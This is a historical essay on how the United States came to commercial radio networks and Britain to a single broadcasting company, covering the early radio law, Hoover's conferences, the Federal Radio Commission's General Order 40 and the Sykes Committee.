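# What early broadcasting institutions reveal about steering general-purpose information technology

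## What did states have to decide when broadcasting began?

Broadcasting means sending sound, and later pictures, by radio to anyone within range who owns a receiver. Regular services began around 1920. Countries used similar equipment but organised broadcasting very differently. In the United States, private companies sold advertising time and linked their stations, usually by telephone line, into networks that carried the same programmes. Britain gave the whole service to one public corporation and charged the owners of receivers for it. In the Netherlands, religious and political associations filled the airtime, and in several other countries the government ran the stations itself. Historians disagree about how much room the technology left for this variety, and about how much the first few years settled permanently. Both questions depend on what states had to decide and what law they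 already had when broadcasting began.

### From telegraph to broadcast

Radio began as a telegraph without wires. Heinrich Hertz, a German physicist, showed between 1886 and 1889 how to produce and detect radio waves, and Guglielmo Marconi turned the discovery into a message service. *A Tower in Babel* (Barnouw, 1966) describes the apparatus Marconi tested near Bologna in 1895. A Morse key switched a spark on and off, an antenna sent out the waves, and metal filings in a glass tube at the receiving end clung together whenever a wave struck them. The Italian government turned the invention down, and Marconi took it to England, where backers formed a company around his patent in 1897. A year later the company earned its first revenue, from equipment for lighthouses.

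Sparks suit dots and dashes but not voices, because each spark produces a burst of waves that quickly dies away, and speech needs a steady wave whose strength can rise and fall with the sound. The American Historical Association's *How Far Should the Government Control Radio?* (1946) dates the shift from code to voice to 1907, when the American inventor Lee de Forest produced the "grid" tube, a vacuum tube in which a weak signal controls a much stronger current. De Forest asked a Swedish concert singer to sing into the equipment in his laboratory, and a wireless operator at the Brooklyn Navy Yard happened to hear her. Engineers later used such tubes to generate the steady wave as well as to detect and amplify it.

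The large electrical companies saw radio as a substitute for the telephone, a link between two points, rather than as a new medium. Bell Telephone controlled many radio patents because it feared a rival to its wires, and Westinghouse, General Electric and American Marconi shared its view of radio. The idea of entertaining many people at once was older than radio. Barnouw recounts that in 1890 eight hundred people at a hotel in Saratoga listened by telephone wire to a concert at Madison Square Garden. The telephone company did little more with the idea, because two-way talk was profitable enough. No licensed station offered a regular service to the general public until 1920, when KDKA in Pittsburgh began one. More than five hundred American stations went on the air in 1922 alone.

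Stations soon interfered with one another. A receiver picks out a station by tuning to its frequency, the number of waves per second. (Early laws use wavelength instead: a 300-metre wave has a frequency of 1,000 kilohertz, and a 600-metre wave has half that.) The spectrum, the range of radio frequencies, has room for only so many stations, because two on the same or nearby frequencies interfere if a listener is within reach of both. Telegraphists suffered from interference too, but they could ask for a message again, while broadcast listeners could not. The international rules of 1906, reprinted in Howeth's (1963) *History of Communications-Electronics in the United States Navy*, allowed three repetitions of a doubtful telegram. Some receivers could also cause interference, because they gave off waves of their own. A British permit described in the Museum of Technology's *Wireless Telegraphy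 License 1923* forbade the holder to connect an oscillator directly to the aerial between nine and eleven in the evening on wavelengths from 300 to 500 metres.

How to pay for broadcasting was a harder question. Smulyan (1994) writes in *Selling Radio* that in 1920 "no one knew how to make money from broadcasting." A telegraph company could bill the sender of each message, but a broadcaster sent one programme to everybody, and an extra listener cost it nothing. Anyone who bought a receiving set could listen, and stations in the 1920s could not tell who was listening or cut off those who had not paid.

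Radio waves also cross borders. A government could control transmitters on its own soil but not the foreign programmes its citizens picked up at home, and states within a federation had the same problem with each other's broadcasts. The *Yale Law Journal* concluded in 1929 that the need for unified federal control was obvious. Kirkpatrick, who quotes the passage, is less sure, and argues that the standard history has marginalised local and regional rule-making.

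Broadcasting was one of many uses of radio, and a late one. Radio fits what economists call a general-purpose technology, one that has many uses across society, keeps improving and prompts further inventions. Lighthouse services and navies were the first to want it. Ships used it to call for help, and armed forces relied on it in the First World War. Navigators, who need the exact time to work out their longitude, could set their clocks by it. *Radio Act of 1912*, a chapter of an early radio handbook, lists stations that sent each tick of a standard clock as a dot for five minutes and marked the hour with a dash. Vacuum tubes later replaced spark transmitters, and television and radar followed. By 1920 the earlier users had frequencies and the backing of laws and government departments, so states had to fit broadcasting around existing users such as the navy.

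### Five decisions

Any state that allowed broadcasting had to settle, on purpose or by default, who could transmit, who owned the stations, who paid, who controlled the programmes and who supervised the system. Together, the answers can be called the institutional form of a country's broadcasting.

Because the spectrum is limited, somebody has to decide who may use it. A state can license everyone who applies, choose among applicants, or give the whole service to a single body. Where the law allowed it, many kinds of organisation wanted to broadcast. Barnouw counts some 72 universities, colleges and schools, 69 newspapers, 29 department stores and 12 religious organisations among the American licence holders of January 1923, along with the electrical companies and a few car dealers, theatres and banks.

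Who owns the transmitters is a separate question from who may broadcast. A government can license private firms that own their transmitters, or it can own the transmitters and let others make the programmes.

Money for broadcasting can come from advertisers, taxes, members' subscriptions, profits on selling receivers, or a licence fee charged to owners of receivers. Only the licence fee requires the legal power to forbid people to listen without a permit, and early statutes did not always grant that power clearly. As late as 1926, an Irish minister told the Irish parliament that a new bill would remove the ambiguity about reception in the British act of 1904 (Oireachtas, 1926).

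Control of content means deciding day to day what is broadcast. A station's owner, a sponsor, an independent board or a minister can hold this control. Supervision is the outside check on whoever holds it, and can be narrow or broad. A post office may check only frequencies and transmitting power, while a commission may judge a station's programmes when its licence comes up for renewal.

The answers to these questions depend on one another. A state with a single national broadcaster does not have to divide frequencies among domestic rivals, but control of content matters much more. A station funded by advertising does not need government money, but it has to broadcast whatever draws an audience. If the legislature does not decide how to fund broadcasting, it in effect leaves broadcasting to whoever can find the money.

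### The law in force by 1914

The lawmakers who wrote the first radio statutes were concerned with messages, especially those to and from ships, and none of them had broadcasting in mind.

The international rules grew out of a dispute over the Marconi company's position that stations with its equipment should not exchange messages with stations that used other systems. The German delegate to the first conference, held in Berlin in 1903, argued that only an end to monopoly and rules on interference could prevent "une guerre de tous contre tous", a war of all against all, according to a record held by the International Telecommunication Union (ITU). Britain and Italy led the opposition. Both had contracts with Marconi that barred them from exchanging messages with other systems, as the American ambassador explained in a dispatch on the second conference, *Ambassador Tower to the Secretary of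 State* (1906). To the objection that different systems could not work together, the American delegates replied that their own navy used eight. The chief British delegate promised to fight them "tooth and nail" when they demanded free exchange between ships as well.

They largely won. Article 3 of the convention that 27 governments signed in November 1906 required coast and ship stations to exchange telegrams whatever system they used (UK Treaty Series, *International Radiotelegraphic Convention*, 1909). Other articles required stations to avoid disturbing each other "as far as possible", gave distress calls absolute priority, and exempted naval and military stations from everything except those two duties. Britain obtained the right to exempt some coast stations, provided that it opened others nearby. It did not join a supplementary agreement on traffic between ships. Italy signed on the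 condition that it could delay ratification until its Marconi contracts expired, or until an earlier date if it could negotiate one. A successor convention of 1912 still covered stations for public correspondence between the land and ships at sea (UK Treaty Series, 1913).

Britain had legislated two years before the Berlin agreement. Its Wireless Telegraphy Act of 1904 required every wireless station to have a licence from the Postmaster General, the minister who already held a monopoly of the telegraph. Lord Selborne gave the government's reasons to the House of Lords, as recorded in Hansard (1904), the record of parliamentary debates. He said that anybody could set up a station and talk to ships or across the Channel, which endangered national defence. He also argued that uncontrolled competing stations along the coast would make one another useless, and that private owners might acquire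 "vested rights" that the state would later have to buy out at immense cost. But Selborne did not want to stifle inventors, and he stressed that the measure would expire in two years. The Commons had softened it two days earlier. Hansard (1904) records one amendment to protect the use of electrical apparatus for working machinery, and another to allow cheap licences for stations sending news to newspapers. The newspaper licences were the closest the debate came to a mass audience, which would still have read the news in print.

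The U.S. Congress (1912) treated permission differently. It required a licence for any station whose signals crossed a state line or interfered with signals that did, but told the Secretary of Commerce and Labor to grant it "upon application". The act itself set the detailed rules. Private stations could not use wavelengths between 600 and 1,600 metres, which were reserved for the government. Amateurs were limited to wavelengths of 200 metres or less and to one kilowatt of power. Private shore stations that disturbed a nearby naval station had to stop transmitting for the first quarter of every hour. One rule limited the "logarithmic decrement", a measure of how fast each burst from a spark dies away, to 0.2 per oscillation, because a burst that fades quickly spreads over more of the spectrum. Each swing of the wave therefore had to be at least *e*<sup>−0.2</sup>, or about 82 per cent, as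 large as the one before. Ships in distress were exempt, and could tune their transmitters to cause as much interference as possible.

Congress gave the Secretary no power to turn an applicant away because the airwaves were full. The Attorney General pointed this out within three months. The issue reached the courts after Herbert Hoover, as Secretary of Commerce, refused to renew the licence of a New York telegraph company because he could find no wavelength on which it would not disturb other stations. In *Hoover v. Intercity Radio Co. Inc*, Justice Van Orsdel (1923) held that the Secretary could pick the wavelength that would do least harm but had to issue the licence. The judge relied partly on the House committee's report of 1912, which had compared the scheme to the registration of some 25,000 merchant vessels. Registration works well enough when newcomers do not crowd out those already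 registered, but beyond a certain number, new radio stations interfere with existing ones.

In 1914 the rules on payment and content treated radio as a telegraph service. Senders paid by the word, up to 60 centimes for the shore station and 40 for the ship. The Berlin regulations prohibited "superfluous signals and words" at public stations, which would have ruled out most of what broadcasters later sent. American law made it a crime for an operator to disclose a message to anyone but the person it was meant for. States therefore entered the 1920s with working answers about who could transmit and who supervised, but with almost nothing they could use to decide who should pay for broadcasting or control the programmes.

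### Determinism, junctures and lock-in

Scholars who try to explain what states did next use four terms that are easy to run together.

Technological determinism is the view that a technology's properties fix, or narrowly limit, the institutions that grow around it. It would gain support if states with different politics independently made the same choices, or if there was a choice that no state managed to make work. Lasting differences between countries with the same equipment count against the strong version of this view, but less so against the weak version, which claims only that some options were never open.

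A critical juncture is a short period in which several outcomes are possible and the choice made has lasting effects. In *The Modern Stentors*, Rosen (1980) makes this kind of claim about American broadcasting, arguing that its development was not inevitable and that it might have become a state enterprise. To support this claim, a historian has to show that people with the power to act seriously considered the alternative and that a decision could have gone the other way. If conditions before 1920 already predict the result, that counts against a juncture. According to Berkman's *The Not Quite So Inevitable Origins of Commercial Broadcasting in America*, other broadcast historians take this view, holding that differing values, class structures and political systems made each country's system inevitable. Rosen's "crucial years" also run from 1920 to 1934, which is rather long for a juncture.

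Path dependence means that later outcomes depend on the order of earlier events, not only on present conditions. Italy's position in 1906 is a small example, since a contract signed before that year's conference limited what its delegates could agree to. The best test is a pair of countries that started broadcasting differently but came to resemble each other in wealth, politics and technology. The starting point probably still matters if their broadcasting systems remain different, but not if they converge.

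Lock-in occurs when an arrangement persists because changing it has become too difficult or expensive, even if people would now prefer another. It can arise in several ways, including through the vested rights that worried Selborne. Long survival does not prove lock-in, because people also keep arrangements that they like or have no reason to revisit. Selborne's act was due to lapse in 1906, but the Museum of Technology's permit shows that Britons were still applying for licences under it in 1923. To call this lock-in, we would need evidence that somebody wanted to replace the act but gave up because doing so was too difficult or expensive.

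## How did the United States come to have commercial networks?

By 1934 two companies that sold airtime to advertisers dominated American radio, and stations run by colleges, churches and trade unions had almost vanished. This happened through business deals, a court case that the government lost and a reassignment of frequencies, not because a statute ordered it. Congress voted on an alternative only after most of the change had happened.

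### Airtime for sale

The Radio Corporation of America (RCA) began as a telegraph business. In 1919 General Electric was negotiating to sell its powerful long-distance transmitter to the British Marconi company. The US Navy objected, and with its encouragement General Electric founded RCA that October. The new company took over Marconi's American subsidiary. Over the next two years General Electric, RCA, Westinghouse and American Telephone and Telegraph (AT&T) agreed to share their radio patents, because none of them could build modern equipment without the others' inventions. The first agreement came before KDKA went on the air, and the partners later quarrelled over which of them had the right to broadcast for money.

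Broadcasting made little money at first. Westinghouse ran KDKA to sell receivers, and newspapers and department stores ran stations for publicity. *An Almost Incredible Absurdity for a Democracy* (McChesney, 1991) reports that as late as 1929, the industry and its regulator commonly assumed that few if any private stations made a profit from broadcasting itself. Meanwhile, costs rose. According to Weeks's thesis on early radio, stations had to keep replacing their equipment, performers began to ask for fees, and ASCAP, which collected royalties for composers, wanted payment for music.

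AT&T tried another approach in New York in 1922 with a station called WEAF, which it ran rather like a telephone exchange. Anyone could pay a toll to address whoever was listening. The first customer, that August, was a property company selling flats in Queens. Weeks finds that this "toll broadcasting" attracted local advertisers only slowly, and that the 1924 election campaign pointed the way to advertising-funded national radio.

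Smulyan describes three ways national radio could have reached distant listeners: a few "super-power" transmitters, short-wave signals for local stations to pick up and rebroadcast, and wires between stations. Broadcasters settled on wires, which were expensive to rent. In 1926 AT&T sold WEAF to RCA and left broadcasting, but it kept renting out the wires. RCA, General Electric and Westinghouse set up the National Broadcasting Company (NBC) to run a network, and the rival Columbia Broadcasting System (CBS) followed in 1927. NBC promised to sell only enough advertising to pay for good programmes without advertisements.

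### Hoover's four conferences

As Secretary of Commerce, Hoover had to manage radio's growth under the act of 1912. In *Radio Gets Policeman*, he recalled telling a conference in February 1922 that more than 600,000 Americans had receivers, up from fewer than 50,000 a year earlier. He had called the conference because he feared a monopoly.

The conference's thirteen members were mostly officials and engineers, and they distrusted advertising. The Radio Service Bulletin's *Report of Department of Commerce Conference on Radio Telephony* (1922) ranks broadcasters in order of priority: government stations, public institutions such as universities, private owners such as shops and newspapers, and finally toll stations. Universities would have had a normal range of 250 miles, and private and toll stations 50 miles. The conference wanted to ban direct advertising completely and let sponsors give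 little more than their names. In a speech quoted by the website Radio Survivor, Hoover agreed that it was inconceivable to let such a service be "drowned in advertising chatter". If Congress had enacted this ranking, American radio would have started with nearly the reverse of the priorities it ended up with. But the conference could only advise, and Congress did not pass a new radio act for another five years.

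Hoover therefore governed by consent. The second conference, in 1923, agreed to give each station its own wavelength as far as possible; they had previously all shared two. By the third he was calling the arrangement "an experiment in industrial self-government". In his opening speech, printed in the Department of Commerce's *Recommendations for Regulation of Radio* (1924), he estimated that American broadcasting cost $10 million a year and had no substantial income. He saw no practical way to charge listeners, and he thought direct advertising was the quickest way to kill broadcasting. He proposed a cooperative that would supply member stations with national programmes, modelled on the press associations through which newspapers shared news, but did not say how the members would pay for it.

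Hoover also told the conference that, of the 533 stations on the air in September 1924, manufacturers, dealers, shops and publishers owned 276, while schools, churches, public agencies and clubs owned 144, or 27 per cent. McChesney puts the number of non-profit stations in 1925 at well over 200, about two-fifths of the total. The figures may differ partly because the department's categories left out more than a hundred stations.

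About 500 people came to the fourth conference in November 1925, and by then the channels were full. The Department of Commerce's *Proceedings of the Fourth National Radio Conference* (1926) lists 578 stations on 89 channels, with more than 175 applications waiting. Hoover said that the country could no longer give a channel to everyone who could afford a transmitter. He also opposed making stations share time any further, warning that it would drive the best ones out. A good station now cost more than $150,000 to build and up to $100,000 a year to run, and most of the running costs were the same whether it broadcast one day a week or seven.

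The conference agreed that service to the listener should decide who got a licence. Hoover wanted local communities to have a large say in that choice, but a committee advised against regional bodies, partly because it expected political trouble. The agricultural colleges asked for definite provision within the broadcast band. A committee backed their request but found no new channels for them. The conference still disapproved of hard-sell advertising, but it no longer wanted a ban and resolved that the industry should solve the problem itself.

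### The Zenith case and the Radio Act

The Zenith Radio Corporation of Chicago had a licence to broadcast only on Thursdays from ten until midnight, and then only if General Electric did not want the time for its Denver station. In December 1925 Zenith began broadcasting at other hours on 329.5 metres (about 910 kilohertz), one of six channels that the United States had informally left to Canada, and the government prosecuted the company.

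In *United States v. Zenith Radio Corporation*, Judge Wilkerson (1926) found for the company. He held that Congress had written the regulations into the act of 1912 and had given the Secretary no power to add to them. The act did say that a licence should state a station's hours, but its only rule on dividing time protected naval and military stations. A broader reading would also have raised a constitutional problem. Wilkerson asked what "test or standard" Congress had given the Secretary for dividing an evening between Zenith and General Electric. He read the act narrowly to avoid deciding the constitutional question, so McChesney is wrong to describe the decision as a ruling that Hoover's licensing was unconstitutional.

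In July 1926 the Attorney General advised that Hoover could not assign channels, limit power or fix hours. Some 200 new stations went on the air, total power rose by 75 per cent, and few stations kept off frequencies that others were using. Some owners began to claim their wavelengths as property. In December Congress passed a temporary resolution, quoted in the U.S. Code, which cut broadcasting licences to ninety days and made every applicant sign away any claim to a wavelength. (The economists Ronald Coase and Thomas Hazlett later argued that property rights would have been the better cure for interference.)

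The Radio Act followed in February 1927. It was emergency legislation, and McChesney finds almost no discussion in Congress of what kind of broadcasting system it would create. The Act set up a Federal Radio Commission of five members, one for each "zone" of the country, and told them to grant licences according to "public interest, convenience, or necessity". This standard supplied the test that Wilkerson had found missing, but it gave the commissioners little help in choosing between two applicants for the same channel.

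Congress expected the commission to finish its main work in a year, and it remained a temporary body until December 1929 (Federal Radio Commission, 1930). It was also weak. Its first chairman, Admiral W. H. G. Bullard, who had helped persuade General Electric to found RCA, died in November 1927. By then another commissioner had died and a third, Henry Bellows, had resigned. For several months, only one of the remaining members had Senate confirmation. The commission had no legal division until June 1928 and no engineering division until August, the month it redrew the whole broadcast band.

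### Forty clear channels

The broadcast band ran from 550 to 1,500 kilohertz, which gave 96 channels spaced 10 kilohertz apart. Canada had exclusive use of six. The Federal Radio Commission (1928) counted 698 stations on the other 90 in July 1927. The commission first moved stations in the same large city farther apart in frequency, which did little for rural listeners, whose trouble came from distant stations sharing a channel. Two transmitters on the same channel rarely keep to exactly the same frequency. If one runs at 1,000 kilohertz and the other at 1,001, a receiver that picks up both produces a whistle at the difference, 1,000 cycles a second. This can happen even when one signal is too weak for anyone to follow its programme, so a station could spoil reception far outside the area it served.

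Engineers proposed sorting the channels into three kinds. Each "exclusive" channel would carry one powerful station that could reach distant farms without whistling interference. Each "regional" channel would have two or three stations, and a few "local" channels would go to small stations. The engineers preferred a plan with 50 exclusive channels. Trade associations of broadcasters, dealers and manufacturers asked the commission to change as little as possible.

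Meanwhile, Congress had made some kind of reshuffle hard to avoid. The Davis amendment of March 1928 required equal shares of licences, channels, hours and power for all five zones, although the western zone was almost fourteen times the size of the north-eastern one and had less than half its population. Most of the commissioners thought this required them to reallocate the whole band at once. They first told 164 stations to prove that they served the public interest. After two weeks of hearings in July, 62 of these stations lost or gave up their licences, about half because they had offered no defence.

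General Order 40, issued on 30 August 1928, took effect on 11 November and gave nearly every station a new frequency and power limit. Forty of the 90 channels, eight in each zone, became "clear" channels, each reserved for one station with power of up to 50,000 watts. The other 600 or so stations had to share the remaining 50 channels, an average of twelve to a channel. Stations on the same channel could broadcast at the same time if they were far apart and kept their power low, but those in the same region had to take turns.

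According to McChesney, three commissioners with close ties to the industry drew up the plan in unpublicised meetings with commercial broadcasters and radio engineers, many of whom worked for those broadcasters. The process was not entirely closed, since the commission held a hearing in April that, according to its report, practically every interest concerned with broadcasting attended. But the trade associations had asked for that hearing, and Louis Caldwell, who was among those submitting proposals, represented several individual stations. Two months later he became the commission's general counsel.

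The commission recognised that networks might fill the clear channels with identical programmes, which would waste much of the benefit to distant listeners. Nine days after General Order 40, it ruled that clear-channel stations within 300 miles of each other could not normally carry the same programme for more than one hour an evening. According to the Radio Service Bulletin's *General Orders of the Federal Radio Commission* (1928), the commission postponed this rule five times and repealed it in December 1929, before it had taken effect, so as not to interrupt "high-class chain programs".

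The order did not bar non-profit stations, but the licensing procedure weakened them. Licences lasted three months, and when they expired anyone could apply for a station's frequency. The commission usually made the rivals share it and gave most of the hours to the one it thought more deserving. If a company with a new transmitter challenged a college and won two-thirds of the week, the college lost listeners and funders had less reason to support it, while its costs, as Hoover had pointed out in 1925, stayed much the same. By the next challenge it had older equipment and a thinner schedule, and the commission could cite both as reasons to cut its hours again. In this way the number of stations fell by more than 100 by the autumn of 1929, although the commission refused few renewals outright.

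Most of the gains went to the networks. NBC and CBS had 44 affiliates (stations that carried their programmes) in 1927, or 6.4 per cent of all stations. Within four years they had 30 per cent, and they owned or supplied all but three of the 40 clear-channel stations. Counting hours on the air and transmitting power as well, McChesney puts their share of American broadcasting at nearly 70 per cent by 1931. Advertising, which had barely existed on a national scale before 1928, reached $72 million a year by 1934. Non-profit stations fell from about 200 in 1927 to less than a third of that in 1933, and nearly all those left had low power and restricted hours. By 1934 they accounted for 2 per cent of broadcast time.

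### "Propaganda stations"

The commission defended its preference in public. The Federal Radio Commission (1929) reprints the reasons it gave the court of appeals in several disputes. In one, *Great Lakes Broadcasting Co. v. Federal Radio Commission*, three Chicago-area stations were competing for hours on one channel. Their owners were a group of electricity and other utility companies, an agricultural company, and the preacher Wilbur Glenn Voliva.

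The commission saw a broadcaster as a kind of public utility, more like an electricity company than a telephone company. A telephone company has to carry everybody's messages on equal terms. If stations had the same duty, the commission argued, thousands of people would demand the microphone and push the better programmes off the air. An electricity company must supply every customer but need not buy coal from everyone who offers it. On this view, a station had a duty to listeners rather than speakers, and had to offer something to every substantial group of listeners, with music, religion, education, news and discussion in fair proportion.

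A station devoted to one creed or cause failed this test. The commission wrote that the band did not have room for every school of thought to have "its mouthpiece in the ether", and that licensing only some would be unfair to the others. It called such broadcasters "propaganda stations", adding that it did not mean the term as an insult. It would not close the existing ones, but it would give them the less desirable positions. The commission said their ideas could reach the public through the general stations, which would no doubt make room for anything important enough.

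The commission treated organised labour in the same way. The Chicago Federation of Labor asked for better facilities for its station, WCFL, arguing that the station served union members. The commission replied that the country's nearly five million Masons and about as many Odd Fellows could ask for channels too, and that giving the Methodists a channel would entitle the Baptists and Catholics to theirs.

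This is a serious argument when there are so few channels, and the commission attached a real obligation to it by expecting stations to air opposing views on public questions. The argument is weakest on advertising. The commission admitted that advertisers also use stations for private ends, but excused this because "without advertising, broadcasting would not exist". Yet about 200 non-profit stations were on the air in 1927, and most of them had started without advertising. McChesney says that the commission applied the propaganda label to educational as well as religious broadcasters. However, the passages from the court cases name "religious or similar organizations", do not mention colleges, and list education among the things a good station should offer. Even so, the number of college stations fell from about 100 in 1927 to fewer than half that by 1930.

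### The campaign for reserved channels

General Order 40 provoked organised opposition. The main group, the National Committee on Education by Radio, formed in 1930 from nine educational organisations with a five-year grant of $200,000 from the Payne Fund, a private foundation. Its allies included much of the labour movement, newspapers that were losing advertising to radio, and the Paulist Fathers, a Catholic order whose New York station, WLWL, constantly had to defend its broadcasting hours. The American Civil Liberties Union joined on free-speech grounds. These groups did not agree on a single alternative, but most wanted a large non-profit sector that the government would not run.

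They had some reason for hope. *Business Week* warned in 1932 of "a revolt of listeners" against advertising. Even Harold Lafount, the commissioner who defended commercial radio most strongly, said that an angry public was besieging Congress. Bellows, the former commissioner who had become chief lobbyist for the National Association of Broadcasters, told its members in 1931 that the structure of American broadcasting was "in very serious danger".

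A bill by Senator Simeon Fess of Ohio to reserve 15 per cent of channels for non-profit use was before Congress from 1931 to 1933 but never passed. The next opportunity to reserve channels came when President Roosevelt asked for one agency to regulate telephones, telegraphs and radio. The Senate Committee on Interstate Commerce's hearing record, *Federal Communications Commission* (1934), shows that the committee heard both sides in March. Father John Harney of the Paulists and Edward Nockels of the Chicago labour federation spoke on one side, and Bellows and David Sarnoff of RCA spoke on the other. Under the bill to create the agency, a broadcaster was not a "common carrier", so stations would have no general duty to carry other people's messages.

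Two members of that committee, Robert Wagner of New York and Henry Hatfield of West Virginia, then proposed an amendment to reserve 25 per cent of the channels for non-profit broadcasters. It would have let these broadcasters sell enough airtime to support themselves, which let opponents say that the reformers wanted to go into the advertising business too. The Senate rejected the amendment in May 1934 by 42 votes to 23, the closest the reformers came to succeeding. If ten senators had changed sides, the amendment would have passed the Senate, although the House and the President would still have had to agree.

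The Communications Act of 1934 kept the public interest standard and replaced the Radio Commission with a Federal Communications Commission. It also ordered the new commission to study whether Congress should reserve a fixed share of channels for non-profit broadcasters. The reformers had been asking for a study since 1932, but they wanted a body independent of the regulator to conduct it. After hearings that autumn, the commission advised Congress in January 1935 against reserving any channels, arguing that non-profit groups could get the time they needed on commercial stations. One educator had said in 1931 that a decade of trying had proved this arrangement unworkable.

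### Industry victory, or something else?

McChesney reads these events as the victory of an industry over the public. In his account, the commission settled the structure of American broadcasting in 1928 with almost no input from Congress or the public, and by the time an opposition had organised, the networks were rich enough to defeat it. The chronology supports an important part of this account, because the networks were small and national advertising was only beginning when the commission drew up General Order 40. The commission was therefore not simply ratifying an existing system.

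Other accounts put more weight on what listeners wanted. Smulyan, who also denies that the outcome was inevitable, argues that they wanted national radio because it offered professional performers and important events that local stations could not match. Hoover said much the same in 1925, after millions had followed the baseball World Series by radio. But in 1924 he had also received thousands of letters in ten days from people who feared that super-power stations would drown out their local ones. It is hard to learn much more about listeners' wishes from the surviving evidence because, as Smulyan warns, broadcasters kept the letters that made radio look like a good advertising medium, and advertisers' surveys had a similar bias. By 1932, many listeners seem to have enjoyed network programmes but resented the advertisements.

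Smulyan gives the cost of the wires a larger role. Once broadcasters had chosen wires for national service, they needed a large and regular income to rent them, and advertising could provide it. Many advertisers doubted that radio would sell anything, so the networks had to campaign to convince them. Smulyan's account explains better than McChesney's why NBC and CBS needed advertising, but it does not explain why the networks ended up on 37 of the 40 best channels, or why Congress could not reserve a quarter of the band for stations that rented no wires. Smulyan herself thinks that many mixtures of commercial and non-profit radio were possible.

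Many non-profit stations were certainly weak. In Hoover's 1924 count, schools, churches, public agencies and clubs owned only 7 of the stations in the most powerful class, while manufacturers, shops and publishers owned 44. Several hundred non-profit stations had opened by 1925, and many closed before the commission existed. By McChesney's figures, though, their number held at roughly 200 between 1925 and 1927, then fell by more than two-thirds in six years, while the total number of American stations fell by only about a seventh. The Depression hurt colleges and churches in the second half of that period, so the commission did not cause all of the decline. But it counted a lack of money and modern equipment against stations when it allocated broadcasting hours, which made it much harder for poor stations to recover.

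The wording of the law may also have mattered. Ashley (2014), in *The Sociology of Media System Structure*, describes the media scholar Willard Rowland's argument that "public interest" already had an established meaning in 1927. American states had used the phrase since the 1830s to regulate canals, railways and other private businesses with a public function. Rowland argues that by the early twentieth century regulators took it to mean an efficient, privately owned industry under light supervision, and that Congress carried that meaning into radio when it adopted the phrase. The proceedings of 1925 fit this account well, since the National Association of Broadcasters itself asked for a test of "convenience and necessity", with due consideration for existing stations.

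Ashley also reports objections. Caldwell, the commission's former counsel, wrote in 1930 that the phrase meant about as little as it could while still meeting the constitutional requirement for a standard. Regulators later used it in ways broadcasters disliked, such as making NBC sell one of its networks. The commission's reasoning in 1929 suggests a narrower version of Rowland's claim. The commission did borrow from utility law, as he would predict, but there were two models to choose from in utility law. The commissioners considered and rejected the telephone model, which would have given unions and churches a right to buy time on any station.

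## How did Britain come to have a public monopoly?

The Federal Radio Commission had to choose between rival applicants for each channel. British officials expected the same problem in 1922 and avoided it by pressing the applicants to form a single company. Four years later a public corporation took over the company's stations, staff and monopoly. Most of the arguments that a single broadcaster would serve the public best came after it existed.

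### One company from many firms

Briggs, in *The Birth of Broadcasting*, reconstructs the bargaining from Post Office and BBC archives. By the spring of 1922 several firms wanted to broadcast, but under the 1904 act they needed a licence from the Postmaster General, F. G. Kellaway. On 4 May he told the House of Commons that he could not possibly grant every application. He planned to license a limited number of stations in eight areas. Only British makers of wireless equipment could run them, and he would ask the applicants to "come together" and cooperate. In June he added that he did not want the government to do the broadcasting itself.

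Sir Evelyn Murray, the Post Office's senior official, met 28 representatives of the industry on 18 May and asked them for one scheme, or at most two. Patents were the main obstacle. Godfrey Isaacs of Marconi said the company owned 152 and that nobody could run an efficient transmitter without using some of them. He would let a joint company use them, but not a competitor. Three other large firms refused to let Marconi build every station. By late June the Post Office, which still preferred a single company, had agreed to license two, each with its own station in London.

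Isaacs and Archibald McKinstry of Metropolitan-Vickers then settled the matter privately. According to one of McKinstry's allies, McKinstry's side bluffed Isaacs with a document labelled on the cover as the articles of a rival broadcasting company, although the pages inside were about a cinema. The two men agreed that Marconi would equip six of the eight stations and would not sue over patents if other firms equipped the remaining two. More than 200 firms sent representatives to the meeting that formed the British Broadcasting Company on 18 October 1922.

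### Who paid

Any British manufacturer could join the company by buying a £1 share, though the six largest firms put up the original capital and chose most of the directors. Its two main sources of income were licence fees and royalties. Owners of receivers paid the Post Office ten shillings (half a pound) a year for a licence, and the company received five shillings of it. Members also paid the company 10 per cent of the wholesale price of the sets they sold. The company could not pay shareholders more than 7.5 per cent a year. In return, the Post Office promised that until the end of 1924 the ordinary licence would cover only British-made sets with the company's mark. The Postmaster General had banned advertising from the start, and none of the manufacturers objected.

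Like Westinghouse, the British set makers wanted to broadcast to sell receivers. But in America, other firms could sell sets to people who listened to Westinghouse's station, KDKA, without helping to pay for its programmes. The British scheme made every set maker contribute, provided that listeners bought their sets ready-made.

Many listeners built their own sets instead. A ready-made set with two valves (the British word for vacuum tubes) cost £17 10s. in 1923. The Post Office also sold experimenters a ten-shilling licence that let them use any parts, including imported ones, without paying a royalty. Many people who only wanted to hear the concerts applied for it, and others bought no licence. By March 1923 the Post Office had issued only 80,000 licences for the company's sets, and in April the company estimated that there were 200,000 unlicensed listeners. A Marconi employee had predicted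 most of this in September 1922. F. J. Brown, a Post Office official, later admitted to "a series of miscalculations".

The company asked for a special £1 licence for home constructors. Sir William Joynson-Hicks, who had become Postmaster General that spring, thought it ridiculous to charge a man building a cheap crystal set twice as much as one who had bought a hundred-pound receiver. He also refused to prosecute listeners when no suitable licence existed, and threatened to give an experimenter's licence to anyone who filled in the form. The *Daily Express* campaigned against the company and asked for a broadcasting licence of its own. The Post Office turned it down, saying it could not offer the same to every other newspaper. Joynson-Hicks appointed a committee, with 33,000 applications for experimenters' licences still waiting.

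### The Sykes Committee

Joynson-Hicks asked Major-General Sir Frederick Sykes and nine others to consider "the whole question of broadcasting", including whether the existing contracts were desirable. The group included members of parliament, two Post Office officials, a newspaper proprietor and the company's general manager, John Reith. It met 34 times between April and August 1923.

Much of the evidence was about enforcing licences. When a director of the company suggested treating unlicensed listeners like the owners of unlicensed dogs, a committee member replied that "a dog runs about the street and wireless apparatus sits in an attic". The witnesses were evasive about monopoly. The Post Office's solicitor said that the company did not have one, because its licence did not promise to exclude others. The company's directors also denied it, because any British manufacturer could become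 a member. But membership only let a manufacturer buy a share in the sole broadcaster, not compete with it. Charles Trevelyan, a Labour member, asked whether a few separate broadcasters could have avoided interference just as well. According to Briggs, he did not get a clear answer.

The report recommended a single ten-shilling licence for all listeners, with 7s. 6d. going to the company. It also recommended abolishing the royalty and leaving protection from imports to Parliament. The committee rejected advertising, which it thought only a few large firms could afford, "at the risk of lowering the general standard of broadcasting" (reprinted in Terra Media's *Quotes Official*). A business could still give the company a concert and have its name announced. The committee advised the government to "keep its hands free to grant additional licences" rather than endorsing a permanent monopoly,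 and to set up a board to advise the Postmaster General. Trevelyan added a reservation that broadcasting should pass out of private hands altogether.

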